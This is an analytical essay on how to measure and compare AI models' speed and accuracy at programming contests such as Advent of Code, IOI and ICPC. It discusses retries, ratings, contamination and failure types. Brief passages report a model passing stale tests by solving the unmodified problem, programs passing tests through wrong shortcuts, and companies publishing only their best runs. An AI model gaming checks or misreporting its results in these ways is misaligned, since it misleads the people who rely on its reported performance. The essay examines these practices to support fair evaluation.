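Two hours over twelve days is an average of under ten minutes a day. That isn't obviously faster than the best people, since the hundredth finisher took 8:06 on 10 December 2021 and 12:40 two days later. Those were different puzzles, though, and there is no equivalent list for 2025. The average also doesn't show how much the days varied. If they had all taken equally long, running them in parallel would have been twelve times as fast. It was about three to eight times as fast, presumably because a parallel run has to wait for its slowest day. A 30-line program is only about 300 tokens, which take a few seconds to write,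 so nearly all of the ten minutes went on something else.

Unlike parallel sampling, this kind of parallel work gives each copy of the agent a different puzzle, so the copies duplicate little work and the cost should stay about the same. But it was possible only once all twelve puzzles had been released, so no contestant could have done it during the event.

The software developer Armin Ronacher also had Claude Code solve the twelve days. *Advent of Slop* (Ronacher, 2025), a post that Claude wrote at his request, describes human work that timing only the agent would miss. Ronacher first gave the agent a way to use a web browser, so that it could read each puzzle and fetch the input. He then started it again for most puzzles, and skipped days when he had no time. The post gives no solving times. If the set-up had taken an hour and each restart two minutes (both figures are invented), that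 would be 84 minutes of human time on top of a two-hour run. The set-up is done only once, so that hour matters a lot for twelve puzzles and very little for a thousand.

Ronacher asked for programs that ran quickly only after all the puzzles were solved. He set a target of one second for all twelve days combined. The first program for day 10 tried every combination of buttons, which found the answer but would never have finished on larger inputs. A contest judge with a strict time limit might have rejected it.

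Published timings can also be flattering because someone chose which run to publish. If four of five runs on a problem succeed after 4, 6, 7 and 15 minutes and the fifth fails after 30, the best run took 4 minutes and the median success 6.5. But a user who tries once has a one-in-five chance of waiting half an hour without getting a solution. Leaving out failures probably removes the slowest runs, since longer reasoning time went with lower success for most models in the formal-language study. The study concludes that allowing more time is an unreliable way to improve results, but I don't think the correlation shows that, because harder problems would cause both the longer times and the failures. The correlation is still a good reason to report how long the failed runs took.

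Finally, a solving time can be almost meaningless without a price. On the figures above, a single attempt at the 120-line problem costs $1.56 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price and twice that in Fast mode, while a batch of 200 attempts costs $312 at the standard price. A headline could report the time from any of these runs as the time a model took to solve one problem.

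## How to tell whether a model has understood the problem

A model's average solving time is t / p, where t is the time per attempt and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Faster chips reduce only t, while understanding the problem raises p. The formula holds because a failed attempt leaves the model where it started, so the average time T is one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, another T. Solving T = t + (1 − p)T gives T = t / p. With five-minute attempts, the average is 50 minutes at p = 0.1 and under 6 minutes at p = 0.9.

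Penalties widen the difference. A model that submits every attempt collects (1 − p) / p rejections on average before its first success, and ICPC adds 20 minutes for each:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average solving time | With ICPC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 min | 230 min |
| 0.25 | 20 min | 80 min |
| 0.5 | 10 min | 30 min |
| 0.75 | 6.7 min | 13.3 min |
| 0.9 | 5.6 min | 7.8 min |

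A service that runs eight times as fast would cut the 50 minutes in the first row to about 6, but the model would still have 180 minutes of penalties.

### When retries stop helping

The formula describes one model on one problem. A published success rate is an average over many problems, and putting that average into the formula makes the model look faster than it is. Suppose p is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, so the formula gives ten minutes a problem, but the model averages 28 because each hard problem takes 50 minutes on average.

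The same thing happens with a fixed number of tries. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in k tries as 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over all problems. With the mixture above, three tries solve 63.5% of the problems, compared with 87.5% if p were 0.5 for every problem. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over a problem set usually falls much more slowly. The few problems with a tiny p account for most of the remaining failures.

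Retries don't help when a model has no chance of solving a problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini up to ten tries at recent contest problems. At medium reasoning effort, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved none of the hardest problems. Newer models have since solved problems of that kind, but any model will have some problems it cannot solve in any number of tries.

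A misreading can produce that zero on an easy problem. The Advent of Code puzzle for 15 December 2024 resembled the game Sokoban but dropped its rule that the player can push only one box at a time. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both kept writing that rule into their programs. A hundred faster attempts would presumably have contained the same rule.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reading a problem statement correctly and then reads it the same way on every attempt. When it has read the statement correctly, each program it writes succeeds 90% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 45% after one attempt, 49.5% after two, and never more than 50%. A model that fails only through bad luck, with an independent 45% chance on each attempt, would reach 95% after five. Both models have the same success rate on a single attempt, so a tester has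 to run the same problem several times to tell them apart.

Switching to a different model may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that edit and run code on their own, on chains of 20 related requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were independent. Allowing eight attempts raised the share of completed chains from 38–67% on the first attempt to 60–84%, depending on the model, but on 19 chains every model failed every attempt. Some requests may be harder for all models, so it is unknown how much of the overlap comes from shared misreadings.

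### Three failures, one verdict

A program can fail because the model misread the statement, because it chose a wrong or slow method, or because it coded a right method wrongly. The bus problem from the first section allows all of these:

| Failure | Example in the bus problem | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Considers only stretches that begin at the first stop | Wrong answer |
| Wrong method | Uses a technique that works only if no number is negative | Wrong answer |
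| Slow method | Tries every possible stretch | Time limit exceeded |
| Coding slip | Forgets to record the starting total of zero | Wrong answer |

The misreading in the first row gives the right output, 5, for the example in the problem statement, but for the numbers 2, 1 and −1 it gives 0 instead of 2.

The table shows why the judge's verdict is a poor guide to what went wrong. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty levels. When the models had to write a plan before the code, the verdict was "wrong answer" for 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115. Jha and Jha conclude that the bottleneck is algorithmic reasoning, but a misreading or a coding mistake would produce the same verdict.

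The set-up also limits what the study can show about models in late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026. Each model had one attempt of at most 2,048 tokens, compared with the 30,000 reasoning tokens used in the earlier estimates. Claude's compilation errors rose from 9 to 31 when it had to write the plan first, partly because long plans sometimes used up the allowance. Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public tests, so it's unsurprising that only one failure in the whole comparison came from exceeding the time limit.

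Reading a model's failed programs works better. Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists compare 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation logic. It also had 45 more submissions that failed the examples in the problem statement. Humans can run those examples before submitting, but o3-mini had no way to run code, so giving it a simple tool to run them should remove most of that difference.

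*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) altered known contest problems so that the original solution no longer worked, for example by raising the input size or letting the data change between queries. GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems on the first try and 55.8% of the altered ones. Song and colleagues also classified 400 failed GPT-4o programs by hand. Using the old solution accounted for 42.3% of the failures, methods that were too slow for 21.8%, and coding bugs for only 9.0%. *UniCode* (2025), which used language models to sort the errors, also found that errors in modelling the problem and judging its complexity were more common than small coding slips.

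Either of the first two failures can produce an old solution. The model may have overlooked the changed rule, or noticed it and wrongly believed that the old method still worked. A tester often can't tell which happened from the program alone, and so needs checks that change one thing at a time.

### Checking whether the model read the statement correctly

The simplest check is to ask the model to restate the problem before it writes any code, and to have someone who knows the problem read the answer. A restatement can merely rearrange the original words, so the tester should also ask for the correct output on a few small new inputs. In the bus problem, the input 2, 1, −1 would reveal the first misreading.

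In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 explain their solutions to 11 problems from one university contest. An experienced competitor compared the 22 explanations with the official ones. In 21 of them, the model got all the crucial details of the problem right. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 added a restriction that wasn't in the statement and so ruled out valid answers. Seven explanations used a method that was wrong or too slow, including some that described the task correctly. Misreading therefore seems much rarer than choosing a bad method on carefully written contest problems, though this rests on one contest and one expert.

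A model is more likely to misread a problem that resembles a famous one. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the goal of a known problem from maximizing a value to minimizing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the original problem instead, and its program passed because the test still checked for the original answer. When a problem is changed, its tests need to be changed too.

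#### Rewording the statement

If a problem is reworded without changing its correct answers, a model that understands it should do about as well as before. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, 2026) disguised textbook problems as stories about other situations and tested 12 models on them. Average success fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems that have a fast method, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on closely related problems with no known fast method.

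These figures are close to the worst case. A model rewrote each statement for up to ten rounds to make a panel of four other models fail, so a normal rewording should hurt performance less. The averages also include small models such as Gemma 3 4B, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12, solved 94.4% of the disguised problems that have a fast method. Human checkers also rejected 20 of a sample of 480 rewrites for changing the task.

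Alarifi and Alam (2026) ran a milder test in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*. They had GPT-5.5 write each of five tasks in nine styles, including a formal specification, a checklist and a lesson for a student, then ran each version nine times on the same model, for 405 runs in total. Three tasks came from IOI. The other two measured "speed", meaning the largest input the finished program could handle in one second, not how long the model took to solve the task.

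Alarifi and Alam tested prompt style on five tasks and, after correcting for the higher chance of a fluke across several tests, found a significant effect on two. The effect on one of these, a speed task, may be an artefact. They graded the programs in a fixed order on a fanless laptop, and scores fell as the grading went on, possibly because the laptop was heating up. That leaves solid evidence of an effect on one task, a 2022 IOI problem, where the average score ranged from 58 out of 100 for the lesson style to 79 for a prompt that described the task as a competition.

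The differences between runs of the same prompt are more useful for deciding whether to retry. On the other speed task, finding the largest fully connected group in a network, every style had at least one program that got no further than 87 points in the network and at least one that reached 183 or more. Running the model several times and keeping the best program would clearly help there. On the 2024 IOI task, the typical score was between 29 and 31 for every style, which suggests that most runs arrived at a similar partial solution. Another attempt would usually have been a waste of time.

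#### Removing the examples

A problem's examples settle details that its prose leaves open, so removing them shows how much a model depends on them. In *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had ten tries at each problem. Without the examples, its success rate fell from 60.0% to 35.1% on Codeforces problems, and from 53.1% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest and interview problems. When the model first retold each problem as a story, its success rate on Codeforces was 67.6% with the examples and 57.4% without them. Rewording can therefore help as well as hurt, and if a tester tries only one new wording, the result may depend more on that wording than on the model.

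Models used to depend far more on the examples. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that ranked around the middle of the field in simulated contests in 2022, wrote up to a million programs per problem and used the examples to discard nearly all of them. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Ernest Davis (2022) estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without the examples, while most human programmers would manage without them with a little more work. Gemini's success rate on Codeforces fell by a factor of only 1.7 without them.

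Davis also noticed that contest problems have a uniform format. Every AlphaCode problem he looked at put the number of tests on the first line of the input and then listed the tests in order. This saves human contestants time, but he warned that a system trained only on this format might fail if it changed, and said only an experiment could show whether it would. The disguised problems are close to that experiment, although they kept the format and only described it differently. Sayeedi and colleagues attribute 27.1% of the crashes to programs that misread the input format.

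### Checking the method and the code

A brute-force program is the best check on a finished solution. It tries every possibility, so it is slow but easy to get right. For the bus problem it can be this short:

```python
def slow(changes):
    n = len(changes)
    return max((j - i for i in range(n) for j in range(i + 1, n + 1)
                if sum(changes[i:j]) == 0), default=0)
```

There are 137,256 possible lists of one to six stops with whole numbers from −3 to 3, and a laptop can run both programs on all of them in seconds. If the slow program is right, the fast one is wrong wherever they disagree. A program that is too slow for large inputs can still pass this comparison, so the tester also needs to time the fast program on 200,000 stops.

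This check fails if the model writes both programs after misreading the statement, because they will agree on every input. Someone else should write the brute-force program, or at least work out a few of the expected answers by hand. The extra test is useful even when a solution has passed the existing ones. On one AlgoBench problem, the sampled programs passed the functional tests with a shortcut that gives wrong answers on some inputs.

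To separate the method from the code, a tester can give the model the right idea and see whether it can write the program. Hadhoud and colleagues did this with 19 models and 83 contest problems, using explanations by the people who had set or tested the problems. Each model had one attempt in each condition:

| | Statement only | Model writes its own explanation first | Expert explanation supplied |
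|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

GPT-5 failed 32.5% of the problems on its own, and about half as many when given the expert's explanation of the solution. In the remaining failures, it had a correct idea but did not turn it into a correct and fast program. On the hardest third of the problems, the explanation raised its success rate from 37.9% to 62.1%, so it still failed more than a third of them.

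The two studies count coding failures differently, so these results don't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, who attributed 9% of failures to coding bugs. Someone sorting failed programs by hand stops at the first serious error, so if a program uses the wrong method, they can't tell whether the model could have coded the right one. Giving the model the idea for the solution reveals any trouble it has writing the code.

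This test can't separate a misreading from a missing method, because an expert's explanation corrects both. The experts also wrote for experienced competitors and skipped steps, which may have made the remaining code look harder than it was. The models couldn't test their programs, and testing might have caught some of the bugs. It would be better to give the help in stages, first a clear restatement of the problem and then the method. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) describes a contest problem that a model solved only after a single prompt explained how to model the problem, the idea behind the algorithm, the implementation details and the constraints. Because the model received all of this at once, nobody can tell which part it had been missing.

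### How the gap with humans moves

A model whose attempts take t minutes and succeed with probability p is faster, on average, than a person who needs H minutes when p is greater than t / H. To beat the person who took 30 minutes on the bus problem, a model with five-minute attempts needs p above 1/6. To beat the 9.3-minute minimum for a 120-line program, it needs p above 0.54. Even if it never fails, it can't beat the second-placed Advent of Code finisher's time of 3:54.

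The model's speed relative to the 30-minute person is proportional to p. At p = 0.1 the model takes 50 minutes, so it is slower than the person. At p = 0.9 it is 5.4 times as fast as the person, although it writes tokens at the same speed in both cases. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 1 saves only about half a minute, and from there the model can improve only by making its attempts shorter. The argument that a model wins once it understands the problem is therefore nearly right for problems with a high p, as long as the model doesn't spend too many tokens on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.4% suggests that familiar problems with a fast method had reached a high p by late 2026, even when disguised.

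People fail too, so H should include the time they spend on rejected submissions. The formula t / p fits people poorly because they usually repair a rejected program instead of starting again. The fairest comparison uses measured times for both people and models, including the time each spent on problems it did not solve.

### When the statement is incomplete

All of this assumes that the problem statement determines the right answer. The second part of the Advent of Code puzzle for 14 December 2024 asked when a set of moving robots first formed a picture of a Christmas tree, but it never described the picture. A tree drawn in dots could be an outline or a solid triangle, with or without a trunk. The tester in *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* called the task essentially impossible for a model working alone, and counted it as a failure for both models. Human contestants had the same incomplete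 statement, but they could look through candidate pictures and recognise a tree. The tester pointed out that the models could have proposed likely pictures and asked a person to check them, but neither did.

Benchmarks contain vague problem statements too. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) lists several in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming tasks, but warns that a low success rate doesn't prove a statement ambiguous, since the model may just be weak. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) attributes many failures on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of harder tasks, to vague prompts with over-strict tests that rejected solutions based on reasonable assumptions.

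A tester can check whether a problem statement is vague by asking several competent people to work out the answers to a few small inputs separately. If they agree but the model gives different answers, the model has probably misread the statement. If the people disagree, the statement is at fault, and the problem shouldn't count in measuring anyone's speed.

Coding quickly does little to make up for a vague problem statement. Suppose a statement has four equally plausible readings and a model tries them in turn, taking five minutes for each. It would need 2.5 attempts on average, or 12.5 minutes, and ICPC rules would add an average of 30 minutes in penalties for the rejected attempts. If the model instead asked the author a question that took three minutes to answer, it would finish in 8 minutes with no penalties. Trying each reading also works only if a judge rejects the wrong ones. Without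 a judge, the model would stop after its first program, which would be wrong three times out of four, and nobody would find out until they used it.

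## How to set up a fair comparison with human contestants

Ficek and colleagues tested the larger of NVIDIA's two contest models on the 2025 IOI problems under three sets of rules. It scored 304 points out of 600 when it submitted one program per problem, 344 when it submitted ten, and 502 when it submitted all 50 that IOI allows and received its subtask scores after every ten. The gold threshold that year was 438.3, so the model reached gold only under the third set of rules.

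Some of the choices a tester makes in setting up the comparison favour the model and others favour the human contestants, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

### The rules a tester chooses

A model may have seen a past problem and its official solution in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Running the model during the contest, before the problems are public, rules this out, and Ficek and colleagues did so at IOI 2026. The next best option is to use problems released after the model finished training. *IOI* (2026), a benchmark from the AI testing company Vals AI, covers three years of the olympiad, including 2026 problems that meet this condition. Many of the 46 models did worst on the 2026 problems. These models may have remembered answers to the older problems, but the human gold threshold also fell, from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, so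 the new problems were probably just harder. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in all three years.

Under IOI's scoring, an extra submission can never lower a total, and the number allowed can even change which of two models looks better. These are the average scores of NVIDIA's two models on the 2025 problems:

| Submissions per problem | Larger model | Smaller model |
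|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | 291 |
| 10 | 343.9 | 360.6 |
| 50, with feedback after every 10 | 502.0 | 468.2 |

From the second row to the third, the larger model gained 158.1 points and the smaller one 107.6. Feedback probably accounts for much of this. When the larger model wrote 200 programs per problem without any feedback, and Ficek and colleagues counted its best result on each subtask, it reached 505, but that would take four times as many submissions as IOI allows. With feedback, it got almost the same score from 50. (It chose those 50 from up to 1,000 programs, so good selection deserves some of the credit.)

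Feedback helps less when it contains less information. An ICPC judge reports only whether a program passed. On the 2025 ICPC problems, the larger model's average rose only from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved out of 12, and it stopped improving after the second round.

Tools are easier to match. IOI contestants can compile and run their programs but have no internet access. Vals AI gives each model an isolated workspace with a compiler, the problem statement and the sample tests, and blocks the internet so the model can't look up published solutions. Unlike a contestant, the model submits only one program and sees no scores before submitting it. An earlier version of the benchmark included a grading tool, and Vals AI keeps those results on a separate leaderboard because the two versions aren't comparable.

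#### Computing power and the clock

At IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Their procedure allowed 1,800 candidate programs per problem, or 5,400 for a day's three problems. The model averaged roughly 84,000 tokens per attempt on the 2025 problems, and at that rate 5,400 attempts would use about 455 million tokens. Each GPU produced 737 tokens a second, so one GPU would need about 171 hours, and finishing within a five-hour session would take at least 35 GPUs. The procedure would need many more in practice because it runs in rounds, and each round has to wait for the one before it.

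They also chose a compressed version of the model that scored 6.6 percentage points lower on single attempts but ran 3.7 times as fast. This made sense because only the deadline counted, and more attempts helped more than slightly better ones.

A fast model also looks more impressive if the tester counts elapsed time instead of only enforcing a deadline. On Vals AI's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra averaged 31 minutes 40 seconds per problem, so three problems in a row would take 95 minutes of a five-hour session. IOI scoring gives no credit for the 205 minutes left over, but ICPC scoring would count them all in the model's favor. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 averaged 4 hours 18 minutes per problem, so it could finish a day's three problems in time only by working on them all at once, which no contestant can do.

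A fair comparison also needs a rule for when each contestant's clock starts. According to a Google statement that Willison quotes, Google's system started ten minutes after the human teams at the 2025 ICPC finals. Timing it on the teams' clock would add ten minutes of penalty time for each of the ten problems it solved, or 100 minutes in total.

#### Who supervises

Google ran its system remotely under the guidance of ICPC's organisers. IOI did not supervise NVIDIA's run or include it in the official rankings. A supervisor can check the internet restrictions and the submission limit, but it is probably most valuable to check which run counts. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their general procedure five times on the 2026 problems and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.7. The lowest run would have lost to the best human, who scored 498.27. A company that made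 five runs and published the best would gain 24 points over its average without improving the system. NVIDIA reported the score of its one live run, 535.4, and published the later runs separately.

### Medals and percentiles

A tester can compare a model's score with human results by medal, percentile or rating. IOI gives gold to about the top twelfth of contestants, silver to the next sixth and bronze to the next quarter. A single medal can cover a wide range of scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems with 439.28 points, less than one point above the threshold. The 502-point result is also in the gold range, as a perfect 600 would be.

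A percentile is the share of contestants the model beats, so it shows the margin better. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* puts OpenAI's system at the 49th percentile of IOI 2024, just short of a bronze medal, and at the 98th a year later. But a percentile means little unless the reader knows who took part. Each country sends at most four contestants to IOI after several rounds of selection, so the 49th percentile there is far above the average programmer.

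*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) placed 34 models among human contestants by all three methods. It used 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025 in 14 informatics olympiads, with the official tests (about 60 per problem) and partial credit for subtasks where the contest gave it. Human results were available for 46 of the contests. Each model wrote eight C++ programs per problem, and the highest-scoring one counted. That is more generous than a single attempt, but much less generous than 50 submissions with feedback.

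| Model | Gold medals | Any medal | Average percentile | Problems fully solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 88.9% | 81.8 | 63.0% | 2414 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 50.0% | 87.5% | 72.9 | 60.1% | 2205 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.9% | 77.8% | 71.8 | 44.5% | 2192 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 4.2% | 40.3% | 36.0 | 18.3% | 1482 |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, won gold equally often but were nine percentile points apart. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same percentile and rating, but one won gold far more often. This is partly because the gold figures cover all 72 contests, while the percentiles and ratings leave out the 22 from the USA Computing Olympiad, for which the benchmark has no human results. In that olympiad's three lower divisions, the "medal" threshold is the score needed to advance to the next level.

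GPT-5's average percentile also depends on the mix of contests. The model beat 97% of contestants in the easiest quarter or so of the contests and 74% in the hardest, so adding more junior contests would raise the average without any change in the model.

GPT-5 used fewer than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on average. At GPT-6 Astra's speed of 45 tokens a second, generating them would take under seven and a half minutes, less than the 9.3 minutes a fast typist needs to read a statement and type 120 lines. But GPT-5 solved only 34% of the hardest problems, compared with 92% of the easy ones.

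#### Checking for contamination

All 403 problems were public by the time Zou and colleagues tested the models, so they looked for contamination in three ways.

- They compared results by the date of the problem. A model that relied on memory should do worse on problems released after its training data ends, but they found no sharp drop at that point.
- They measured how familiar GPT-OSS-120B was with each statement and official solution, using the average probability it gave to each successive token. Familiarity had almost no correlation with its results.
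- They ran a plagiarism detector on accepted programs by GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. The median similarity to the official solutions was 0.11 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Together these checks make copying unlikely. They are weaker evidence against subtler contamination, where the model has learned the idea behind a solution from a discussion of the contest and then writes its own program. That program would look nothing like the official one, and the wording of the problem statement might be new to the model.

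#### What stronger models spend their tokens on

Zou and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-120B label each part of the models' reasoning as planning, analysis, exploration (dead ends and changes of approach), implementation or checking. Stronger models used a larger share of their tokens for understanding and analysing the problem and a smaller share for exploration. Correct solutions involved more planning and checking than incorrect ones. When GPT-OSS-120B had a larger reasoning budget, it used the extra tokens for analysis, implementation and checking, and explored about as much as before.

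Zou and colleagues conclude that future models should analyse more and explore less. The causation could also run the other way, since a model that recognises the right method early has little left to explore. They also found that the same model explored more on harder problems, which fits this reading.

### Solving for a rating

A rating puts results from different contests on one scale. Codeforces ratings follow the Elo model, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. It estimates the chance that a person with rating R finishes ahead of a contestant with rating r:

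chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R) / 400))

Equal ratings give a chance of one half. If r is 400 points higher than R, the person's chance is 1 in 11.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, used this formula to rate a system in which four model-based agents plan, write, test and attack programs. They ran the system on 12 Codeforces rounds, in one uninterrupted session per round, and counted a problem as solved only if the official judge accepted the program within the round's official duration. For each round, they then did the following:

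1. Insert the model into the official standings by problems solved, then by penalty time.
2. Count the people ahead of it.
3. Find the rating r at which the formula's chances, added up over all human participants, equal that count.

The final rating is the average over the 12 rounds.

Suppose five people with ratings from 1400 to 2200 take part and the model comes third, with two people ahead of it. The chances must therefore add up to 2:

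| Person's rating | Chance of finishing ahead if r = 1800 | If r = 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 1600 | 0.240 | 0.142 |
| 1800 | 0.500 | 0.344 |
| 2000 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| 2200 | 0.909 | 0.840 |
| Expected number ahead | 2.50 | 2.00 |

At 1800 the formula expects 2.5 people ahead, which is too many. The answer is 1912.

The method fails when the model comes first, because nobody is ahead of it and no finite rating makes the chances add up to zero. Li and colleagues stop their search once the error is below one in a million, which in this example gives a rating above 4,600. They give no separate rule for first place.

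Large fields of weaker contestants cause a similar problem. If 10,000 people rated 1400 take part and the model comes second, its rating is 3000, although nobody in the field is close to that level. Third place would give 2880, which is 120 points lower. In a field of 100 such people, second place gives only 2198. Some of the 12 rounds were Codeforces Division 2 rounds, in which all officially ranked participants are rated below 2100.

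The three versions of Solvita, built on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all reached ratings above 3000. Without the four-agent system, the same models reached between 2700 and 2850. Near the top, a difference of one or two places can change a rating by a hundred points or more, so both the ratings and the gap between the two setups are uncertain. Li and colleagues say they chose rounds from after the models' training cut-off. However, those rounds, 952 to 963, took place in mid-2024, and all three models came out in 2026, so the training data may have included the problems. They don't present the results as official Codeforces ratings.

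Zou and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the chances add up to the model's rank rather than to the number of people ahead of it. Third place in the example would then give a rating of 1688 instead of 1912, and first place would give a finite rating, 2161. The choice of version matters less in large fields, except near the top. Zou and colleagues leave out contests with fewer than 15 rated contestants.

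### Newer models

LiveOIBench reflects the models of 2025, and its summary for the 2026 ICML conference still lists GPT-5 as the best. LiveCodeBench Pro, by Zheng and colleagues, keeps adding problems from Codeforces, ICPC and IOI, and olympiad medallists label each one by the kind of algorithm it needs. The benchmark treats each model as a virtual Codeforces contestant and fits its most probable rating, starting from a prior guess. A leaderboard of its results on the website Codesota lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887.

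GPT-5's rating there is 238 points below its LiveOIBench rating. Under the Elo formula, a contestant with a lead that size would finish ahead about 80% of the time, even though both ratings are for GPT-5. The benchmarks use different problems and fit ratings differently, so only ratings from the same benchmark are comparable.

Downloadable models have improved too. Ficek and colleagues gave models one attempt at each LiveCodeBench Pro problem. GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model, scored 66.4%, and GLM 5.2, a 2026 model, scored 83.8%.

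### One submission against fifty

Alarifi and Alam's study of prompt styles also compared GPT-5.5 with IOI contestants. GPT-5.5 submitted one program per run, without feedback, and its score on each task was the average of 81 runs. The contestants were allowed the usual 50 submissions per task and saw their subtask scores after each one. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 scored above the average contestant on one task and below on the other two, and it scored below the average gold medallist on all three.

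Alarifi and Alam list the differences and call the comparison descriptive. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was weaker than the average contestant on two tasks out of three. NVIDIA's larger model gained 198 points over six problems, an average of 33 per problem, by going from one program to 50 submissions with feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged about 31 points on the 2024 task and 25 on the 2025 task, so a gain of that size would more than double both scores. It might gain less, because its runs on the 2024 task mostly arrived at the same partial solution, and it could find out what was missing only from feedback.

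Other conditions favoured GPT-5.5. The tasks came from 2022, 2024 and 2025, so they had been public for some time. The prompts left out the names of the contest and the tasks, but a model can still recognise a problem without them. GPT-5.5 also had no five-hour limit for three tasks.

Alarifi and Alam published every program, so anyone could easily improve the comparison. For each task, they could draw 50 of the 81 runs at random, keep the best result on each subtask, and repeat the draw many times. That would match IOI's scoring rule and submission limit, but not the feedback contestants get on their submissions.

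### Many machines against one person

A common complaint is that a model running on hundreds of machines isn't one contestant. Ficek and colleagues accept the point, and describe their IOI 2026 result as a comparison between systems under the same time and submission limits, not between equal resources. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question:

| Set-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One program, no tools, no feedback | How often does the model get a problem right unaided? |
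| One agent with a compiler, at a speed anyone can buy | Could a member of the public match a contestant by using the model? |
| Many machines, contest rules and deadline | Can any AI system solve these problems in the time allowed? |
| Either kind of system, with every solving time recorded | Who finishes first? |

The complaint is a good reason not to use the third set-up to answer the second question. It doesn't affect the third question, which matters to anyone who wants the problems solved and doesn't care how.

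If hundreds of copies of a model count as one entrant, the human contestants should also count as one, with the best score any of them got on each subtask. Beating that combined score requires solving something that no human in the contest solved. OpenAI's system did this on two problems at the 2026 World Tour Finals.

The complaint is also somewhat weaker now that AI no longer needs an entire data centre to earn full marks. On Vals AI's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra worked as a single coding agent in one workspace, with no score feedback, at an average cost of $6.50 per problem. At that rate, a six-problem olympiad would cost about $39.

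The IOI results can't show whether the model is faster, because IOI scoring ignores solving time. A fair speed comparison needs new, easy problems released to both sides at the same moment, and a single agent running at a stated price and speed.

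## Reading the results of algorithm contests

The contests that AI companies have entered weren't designed as speed tests, so the solving times have to come from scoreboards, company posts and a livestream. A system can beat people by solving the same problems sooner or by solving problems that they can't. Only the first supports the claim that people lose because they read and type slowly.

### Up to sixth place in 2025

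In 2022 DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in recent Codeforces contests with more than 5,000 participants each, and put its average rank in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle. Ficek and colleagues describe AlphaCode as combining training on contest problems with large-scale sampling, then filtering the programs and grouping those that behaved alike. It reached that rank by making many attempts, and a simulated rank is not evidence of speed.

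At IOI 2024, OpenAI used a model specialised for coding, with a hand-engineered procedure for generating and selecting programs, and finished at the 49th percentile. Ficek and colleagues note that a later OpenAI model, o3, passed the gold threshold under the official submission limit, but by then the problems were public. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder.

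Since contestants have an average of 100 minutes per task, it's unlikely that the system lost to those five school pupils because it needed longer to write its programs. It probably lacked a method for the remaining subtasks, or used up its submissions before finding one.

### Twelve problems in Baku

The 2025 ICPC World Finals are much more informative about speed, because the scoreboard lists the minute at which each of the 139 teams solved each problem it solved (ICPC, 2025). St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11 of the 12 problems.

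| Problem | Teams that solved it | Fastest team (minute) | St. Petersburg (minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 138 | 6 | 19 |
| D | 138 | 14 | 37 |
| F | 135 | 17 | 20 |
| I | 135 | 23 | 42 |
| J | 128 | 35 | 81 |
| B | 8 | 53 | 53 |
| K | 72 | 69 | 128 |
| H | 66 | 71 | 195 |
| A | 45 | 73 | 255 |
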